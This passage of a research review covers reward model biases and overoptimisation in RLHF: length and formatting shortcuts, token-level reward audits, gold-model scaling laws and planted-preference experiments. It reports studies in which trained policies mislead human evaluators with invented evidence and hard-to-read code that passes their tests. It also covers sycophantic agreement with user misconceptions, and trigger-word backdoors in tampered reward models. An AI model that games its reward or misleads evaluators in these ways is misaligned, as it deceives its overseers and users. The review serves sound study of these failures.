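This repair depends on finding a direction that contains the unwanted feature and little else. In an invented example, h has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 1 and −0.5. A correct padded answer with h = (2, 3) scores 0.5, and a wrong concise answer with h = (1, 0) scores 1.0, so the wrong answer wins by 0.5. Removing the length direction, (0, 1), changes the scores to 2 and 1, and the correct answer wins. But if the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8), which also contains some correctness, removing it changes the scores to −0.22 and 0.88, and the wrong answer wins by 1.1 instead of the original 0.5.

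For length and hedging, Fein and colleagues found directions that mostly met this condition. The newer models recovered part or most of the accuracy they had lost to padding (see the table above), although the gain for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Position bias fell clearly in only some of the models. Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

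Even a simple direction can contain useful information. In one test, a statement of low, medium or high confidence was appended to correct options to check whether the level a reward model preferred matched its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama, which had been using confidence sensibly, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half of the signal did no harm.

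The method did not work well for sycophancy. On the reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut its agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions where the model was wrong unaided and the user was right, agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues tested whether a simple linear classifier could distinguish the two kinds of agreement from h. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the models, where 0.5 is guessing. For distinguishing padded from concise solutions, the AUC was 0.84 for DeBERTa and almost 1 for the others. The models thus had a distinct, removable signal for length but no clear signal for agreeing with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues also consider a single direction too simple a correction for model style.

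### Scoring every possible one-word answer

All of these tests start from a feature that someone already suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs neither a suspected feature nor rewritten responses. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including fragments of code, emoji and parts of words. Because the search covers every one-token answer to this question, it cannot miss the highest- or lowest-scoring one.

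The top and bottom of the ranking differed between reward models, even ones from the same developer. A small Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. Its Llama-based counterpart ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model had slurs and words for violence at the bottom, and the Llama-based one had mostly code.

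The Llama-based model also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. A low score is not in itself an error, since few people would answer the question with that word, but no sensible reading of human preference ranks it below thousands of meaningless code fragments. Christian and colleagues think it likely that such words occur disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. If so, the models learned to penalise words because of the responses they appeared in, which an audit of lists and length would not have found.

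The search also gives some evidence that some of the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. Christian and colleagues found that some tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. More common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for the words' emotional tone, the effect of frequency was positive and statistically significant in two of the ten models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. How common a word is should have little to do with whether it answers the question, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the base model's tendency to predict common words affects the reward.

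Reward models normally score paragraphs rather than one-word answers. Christian and colleagues report similar biases in short sequences of several tokens, which they searched for by optimisation because there are too many to enumerate. This suggests that the biases are not limited to single tokens, but it remains unclear how much a model's score for the word "freedom" alone predicts its scoring of a long response on an unrelated subject, such as tax advice.

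### What the base model contributes

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could come from the preference data, the training method or the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by members of the same group, separated these explanations. It first repeated the search with 54 prompts and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to others. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The base models already had the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before preference training.

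They then trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with identical data and settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the base models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stabilised without closing. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, but that amount did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model based on Qwen, a family of language models from China.

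Because this experiment changed only the base model, it is the clearest evidence that pretraining can affect rewards, as the theory allowed. There is no correct ranking of love and freedom, so the experiment does not show that either base model is mistaken. But two developers who train different base models on the same raters' choices will get rewards with differences that do not come from those choices.

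### Finding features inside the model, and explanations in words

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data, can also decompose a reward model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies them to edits that reverse a reward model's choice while supposedly preserving the meaning. In one kind, GPT-4o repeatedly rephrased the words that most influenced the score until the choice flipped. Another appended a warning to the better response and an assurance of safety to the worse one. A third used a trigger word in the prompt, which works on models that an attacker has tampered with during training.

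The edits that flipped a choice activated a distinct set of autoencoder features, although the difference was almost invisible in the model's raw activity. Suppressing those features reduced the number of wrong choices without retraining. This supports the idea that some shortcuts can be recognised from the model's internal activity. It is weaker evidence of how often they matter, because the search tries paraphrases until one flips the choice. A warning that a response may be harmful also carries meaning, and a cautious reader might reasonably be put off by it.

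*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation is tested by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Even after the explainer was trained to pass these tests, its explanations passed both in only 38–48% of cases, depending on the models involved. A plausible explanation of why a response won is therefore more likely than not to fail a direct check.

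From 50 pairs scored by a reward model based on the language model Mistral, He and colleagues identified six candidates for reward hacking. These include padding, polished wording, restating what the user said, assertiveness, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence of 80–90%. The last is surprising because Fein found that hedging lowers the score. The two studies used different reward models, but a number may also sound more expert than "I'm not entirely sure." A test that treats both as "uncertainty" could miss this difference.

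### From the reward model's score to the policy's behaviour

A controlled test can show that a reward model's score depends on a feature, at least for the responses tested, but it can't show how much a policy would adopt that feature. One reason is that skew measures only which version scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that prefers lists in 90% of pairs by a margin of 0.01 gives a policy less incentive to write lists than one that prefers them in 60% of pairs by a margin of 1.

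How much a reward model's bias changes the output also depends on the reference policy. Suppose a reward model adds exactly 0.5 to any response that contains a list, and that responses with and without lists are otherwise equally good. The optimal policy at t = 5 multiplies the odds of a list by e^2.5, or about 12. The share of responses with lists rises to 92% if the reference policy wrote them half the time, and to 11% if it wrote them 1% of the time.

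Now suppose that its responses with lists also tend to be worse written, and lose 0.5 for that reason. The two effects cancel, and lists become no more common. Conversely, responses in the two-feature example grew longer even though the reward model gave length no weight. By the covariance identity, the total association between feature and score determines how the policy changes, so the simple comparison that RATE was designed to replace predicts that change better. RATE is still needed to explain the change and to identify what a developer should repair.

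Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 solutions to each of 807 mathematics questions and kept the one each reward model scored highest. The four newer reward models had lost between 7 and 25 points of accuracy when correct solutions were artificially padded, but the small language model rarely wrote solutions that triggered this weakness. Among its solutions to the same question, the correlation between length and score was between -0.03 and 0.03 for these reward models, and removing the length direction changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For DeBERTa, the correlation was 0.30, and removing the length direction raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%.

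Fein and colleagues did not train a policy, and best-of-64 moves a policy only about 3.2 nats from where it started. Reinforcement learning can go further and produce responses unlike any in the audit distribution. Among those responses, a dependence that was harmless among ordinary solutions may start to matter, or the policy may find a feature that nobody thought to vary.

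## Experiments that optimise a policy against a reward model

To find out how much a reward model's errors matter, researchers have to optimise a policy against it and check whether the responses improve. The proxy reward can't be used for this check because it rises whether or not they do. Human raters would have to cast a great many votes, since one training run produces dozens of intermediate policies and neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart. Most experiments therefore replace the raters with a second reward model, whose scores are defined as the true reward.

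### A larger reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the response in each pair that the gold model scored higher as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

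Every proxy was smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and that a small proxy is similarly limited in capturing the preferences of a large gold model.

One of Gao's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy and gold reward models' scores both average 0 over the initial policy's responses. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a longer, confident but wrong answer describing a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

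Scores on a single question jump about, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, d can be calculated directly. With n = 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or 5.91 nats, so d is 2.43. The average gain in gold reward was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and  
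d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy and each method (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and does not fall to zero until about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

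The two-feature example from earlier, in which a reward model gives some weight to length and unusual length lowers true reward, follows the best-of-n formula exactly. Its gain in true reward is d(1.07 − 0.26d), which peaks at d = 2.04, or 4.15 nats. A modest weight on one spurious feature can therefore produce such a curve. Many other errors would produce it too, so we cannot tell from the shape alone which features a policy exploited. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training range, and mention very long answers as a problem they saw in other experiments.

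Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they later ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

### What moves the peak

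Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. β appears in the exponent of the peak's location, so small reductions in it matter a good deal. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to 41 nats and raises the gain to 2.2.

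More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold reward, whereas 8,000 distinct comparisons did, so the problem with the small datasets was too little information rather than too little training.

Policy size made less difference than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. If a more capable policy were better at finding a reward model's weaknesses, that gap should have been wider.

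Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, as in OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation. A developer who finds that quality peaks at 6 nats with best-of-n therefore can't use 6 nats as the limit for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

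Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without the KL penalty that is standard in practice. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much like stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It is compatible with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a well-chosen penalty prevented a collapse in the stand-in for true reward. Stopping training before the peak also avoids the collapse, but both methods require knowing where the peak is.

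Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to forecast the benefit. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single round would give. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

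Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. In most versions of the procedure the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and in all of them a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives. The levelling-off broadly agrees with the forecast, although each round was a full training run rather than a fraction of one.

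### Does accuracy on fixed pairs predict the result?

Developers would like to choose a reward model without training a policy on every candidate. Gao and colleagues report weak evidence that they can. Two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to be about equally robust to best-of-n sampling, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data.

An experiment with generative reward models suggests that this depends on comparing models of the same kind. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two short stories was better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed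 set of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies on each judge's verdicts. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating under the gold model, and in five of them the difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did later, at 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result does not show that reasoning was the cause. These judges are not scalar reward models, but the lesson is the same as with the simulated robots: accuracy on fixed pairs does not measure accuracy on the responses that an optimised policy goes on to write.

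Policy size mattered more here than in Gao's experiments. When trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Perhaps the larger policy found the judge's weaknesses sooner. It may also have moved further from its starting point with each step, which a comparison by steps rather than KL divergence doesn't account for.

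### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The rule comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The gain in average true reward cannot exceed the smaller of two limits. The first is σ√(2K), which applies to any policy that stays within K nats of the reference policy, however good its information. The second depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M responses and provide no information that would distinguish the rest, and the best of 2M normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean.

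In this model, the divergence that a dataset can support grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats of divergence, since log 10 is about 2.3. If the policy moves further than the dataset supports, the extra divergence is not guided by any information about which responses are better.

The researchers tested the rule on language models with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000 (300 for each of 1,000 prompts). For each proxy, the researchers found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts. A straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation among ten versions of the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The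 fit was nearly as good for larger proxies, and somewhat looser when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

The practical message is that returns diminish severely. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 3.21 to 3.55, or about 11%. Going from 600 to 6,000 raises it from 2.53 to 2.95. The later step therefore buys about four fifths as much extra reward as the earlier one, at a cost of 270,000 additional comparisons instead of 5,400. (The fitted line also has an intercept, so the gain itself need not rise by exactly 11%.)

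The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. A line in log M, with no square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the proposed rule when the labels were noisy. Under this simpler rule, the same tenfold increase would raise log M by 22%, which is still small. The experiment also differs from the model, in which a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. The researchers tested their proxies on prompts outside the training data, where a reward model has to generalise from one response to another. The model idealises rewards as independent and normal, though the proposed rule fitted even where the gold scores were visibly skewed.

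Instead of training a policy, the researchers used best-of-n sampling, which reaches only 8 nats at n = 8,192, and an exponential tilt of the same samples. The rule applies to more comparisons of the same kind, drawn from ordinary responses, but not to comparisons chosen to separate one feature from another, such as Moya's ties.

### What a gold model cannot represent

Gold models also make errors, and the experiments treat their scores as the truth. In Gao's riddle, the best of 30,000 answers began "A pothole is a structural vulnerability". Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge", so the experiment counted a wrong answer as better than the right one.

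The most serious case is an error that the gold model shares with the proxy. Suppose that padding an answer adds 0.5 to both models' scores but has no value to people. If a policy learns to pad, both scores will rise by 0.5 and the experiment will record an improvement. Only errors on which the two models differ can show up as overoptimisation. Shared errors are likely because the proxy is trained on the gold model's preference labels and will learn any bias towards length in them. The two models may also have similar base models, which can introduce further shared errors. Gao's gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen. This removes one source of shared error, but the proxies can still learn biases from the gold model's labels.

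For the same reason, these experiments cannot distinguish rater error from genuine preference. Gao and colleagues describe rater error as an additional source of overoptimisation that their design leaves out. Their example is raters choosing options that only appear to match what they want.

The experiment by Raychev and colleagues is an extreme example of this. Their gold model agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had checked it on stories by an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. Someone reading several stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that sees one pair at a time, or a reward model that scores one response at a time, cannot penalise it. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare the best policies from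 the two kinds of judge, it chose the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking. They suggest that part of the verdict-only judges' advantage may come from their resemblance to the gold model, since all of these models are from the Qwen3 family and were trained to answer in the same way.

Gold models can also make reward hacking look worse than it is. If the gold model gives lower scores to text with semicolons and the proxy does not, a policy that uses more semicolons will seem to lose true reward, even though people would not mind them. An optimised policy may also write text unlike anything in either model's training data, so a fall in the gold score could be an error in the gold model. The experiments are good evidence that optimising an imperfect copy of a scoring rule eventually lowers the original score, and that better copies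 delay this. With human preferences, the decline could begin at a higher or lower number of nats than in any of these experiments.

### How much of the gain is length

Gold-model experiments measure the total damage but do not identify the features responsible. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of an ordinary training run's success came from length. They trained a reward model and then a policy on each of three datasets, starting from language models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD has pairs of replies that a language model wrote under instructions designed to make one better than the other.

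Responses became longer in all three settings. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. If training had only made responses longer, the averages within bands would not change. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by 0.02 within bands.

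| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

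The shift towards longer responses accounted for about 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because responses from before and after training overlapped little in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain remained when responses of equal length were compared. On Stack, responses were already near the maximum length before training, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

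These shares describe how the policy gained reward, but they do not show that the reward model rewarded length itself. As in any simple comparison, reward for facts that fit only in a longer answer is counted as an effect of length.

For the results in the lower half of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on the response's length and a target length L. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a response of that length earned 1 and one half as long earned 0.5. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the untrained one. By this measure, training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward model in every setting, including WebGPT, where the reward model had been trained on 19,600 human comparisons.

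Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated judges may have a length bias, but the last row of the table suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight untrained responses gave longer answers than length-only training did on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and on RLCD (117 against 98), yet those answers won only about half the time, so training towards a length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, because repetitive filler is improbable under the reference policy, so the way to write more with the least penalty was to be more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the responses grew to more than 160 tokens in both settings and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

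If this explanation is right, a crude proxy can produce real improvements as long as the reference policy's tendencies keep the text sensible. A rising win rate would then be poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value. However, the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have liked the longer answers too.

Part of the problem arose in the reward models. The longer answer won only 55.7% of WebGPT's human comparisons, but among eight responses to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison through training and found that the reward models' predictions had low confidence for most of them. High-confidence predictions mostly favoured the longer response, even when they were wrong. A slight imbalance in the data can dominate a score if the reward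 model learns little else.

These figures date from 2023 and should not be assumed to apply to current reward models. Fein and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and score in newer models, but the responses they scored were solutions to mathematics problems, which are easier to judge than open-ended answers. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary conversation.

### How little biased data it takes

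Singhal's datasets favoured length by accident, and nobody knew how strong the imbalance had to be to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) controlled the imbalance by deliberately adding a preference for formatting. They first removed from UltraFeedback every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list. Then they added pairs in which a formatted response was preferred to the same response without formatting, and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the mixture.

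Without any planted pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list in 51.0% of test pairs, about what would be expected if it ignored lists. This rose to 71.5% when planted pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to only 61.0% with 0.14% planted pairs, but to 88.0% with 0.7%.

So few pairs could have such an effect partly because the rest of the dataset contained no formatted responses that lost, whereas a real dataset would contain many. The two responses in each planted pair also differed only in formatting, so the reward model could predict the winner only by giving weight to the formatting. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model is to a feature when the rest of its data provide no evidence about it, but is less informative about lists in a dataset where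 they are common. The same sensitivity may explain why small sets of counterfactual pairs can repair a reward model.

The unplanted reward model had a 57.5% preference for bold text, even though bold text had never won or lost a comparison in its training data. The preference may have come from its base model, a chatbot that already used bold text often.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both planted preferences. This model favoured bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. The starting policy used almost no bold text. Two of their methods applied direct preference optimisation to the policy's own responses, with preferences labelled by the reward model. The offline version collected all the responses before training. The iterative version had three rounds, each with a new reference policy and new responses from the latest policy.

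| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline preference optimisation | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative preference optimisation | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The offline and iterative versions both used about 60,000 prompts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. One round of the iterative version, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run. Each later round started from a policy that used more formatting than the one before, which gave the reward model more formatted responses to favour.

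The reward model preferred bold text and lists about equally often on the test pairs, but iterative training multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by about 3.4. The preference rates on the test pairs would therefore not have predicted which format would grow more. The reward margins may have differed between the two formats, and other properties of the responses may also have contributed to the difference in growth.

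The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 10.2% to 33.1% under iterative training. But the benchmark does not correct for formatting, and in Zhang's own tests GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version of an otherwise identical response 89.5% of the time. Accuracy changed little on tests with checkable answers, rising from 76.9% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 30.0% to 30.7% on harder mathematics, and falling from 63.4% to 62.8% on programming. The rise in win rate may have come entirely from formatting, but the small changes in accuracy do not prove this, because the training did not target those skills.

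Reward models designed to ignore such features can still favour them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) used a policy whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI". Three robust designs, including RRM, still gave higher scores to responses with the word. Reinforcement learning raised the word's frequency from 19% to between 59% and 100%, although the language model that had labelled the data chose the version without it in 79% of pairs with similar content.

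## Studies of people: which rewarded features do they want?

Most of the training experiments treated the judgments of a larger reward model or a chatbot as correct, so they could not show when people's choices are mistaken. To find that out, researchers have compared people's choices with other evidence, such as the correct answer, a more careful check, or what people do later.

### Agreement with the user

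Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 properties, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the model

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

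where φ is 1 if response A has more of a property, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else level, no single property changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response to win.

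Matching a user's views can be appropriate rather than sycophantic, as when a user who mentions being vegetarian gets a vegetarian recipe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates appropriate agreement from sycophancy by considering whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. On this evidence, raters favour unwarranted agreement only in some kinds of conversation.

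Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false responses directly, using 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum. They wrote or generated responses that either agreed persuasively with the user or corrected the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the reward for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the researchers had picked each agreeing response out of 4,096 for scoring highest under another of Anthropic's reward models.

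Five crowd workers judged each pair of responses, one agreeing with a user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since they had not stated the belief themselves, they are unlikely to have chosen the falsehood for the pleasure of being agreed with. More probably, the response persuaded them or they already shared the misconception, and they could not look anything up. Either would be a rater error if they wanted the truth, and more votes from similar people would not remove it.

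Such errors can affect which responses a reward model selects. Sharma and colleagues told a language model to agree with users, drew 4,096 responses for each misconception and selected one. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge of truth still selected a sycophantic response in about 25% of cases, because none of the responses was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model selected one in about 75%, so in roughly half of the cases it rejected an available truthful response. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selecting with the reward model still made the responses more truthful. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it had shown both tendencies before this stage began.

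### Confident wording and missed errors

An answer's tone can affect whether people notice its mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested this by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Three groups of crowd workers covered 1,500 responses between them. One group scored quality, another marked errors, and the third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves.

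The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive responses. The crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. Some of that correlation may reflect a real preference, because hedges don't help a reader much when the answer is correct. Good answers may also sound more assured. The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers left refusals out when they compared error rates.

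The crowd workers' error marks also depended on their general impression of a response. They marked a response as less factual when it was shown with a prompt it hadn't been written for, even though they were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. In a regression of quality scores on errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Since different people scored quality and marked errors, the small weight on factual errors could mean that the scorers didn't mind the errors or didn't notice them.

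Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, largely removed this ambiguity by paying evaluators more for correct judgements. Evaluators earned less if they approved a wrong answer, so taste is unlikely to explain why they did so. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

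The researchers trained two policies to answer questions, one with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

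| | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the output, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Share of people's judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

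Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same problems. Evaluators tried at least as hard after training, using their full three minutes on the questions and slightly longer than before on the programs. Policies that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

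After training, the question-answering policies defended wrong answers with selectively quoted passages and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them had to rely more on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of these. In one example, a program written after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

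This is rater error and not just model error, because anyone who had used these evaluators' approval as the true reward would have recorded an improvement. But the conditions made such errors likely. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many for most people to read in three minutes, and evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before training, when guessing would have made them wrong on 50%. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. For these reasons, the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot misleads its raters. Giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent these errors, because the people whose judgements trained the second reward model had no time limit.

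### Advice that people like

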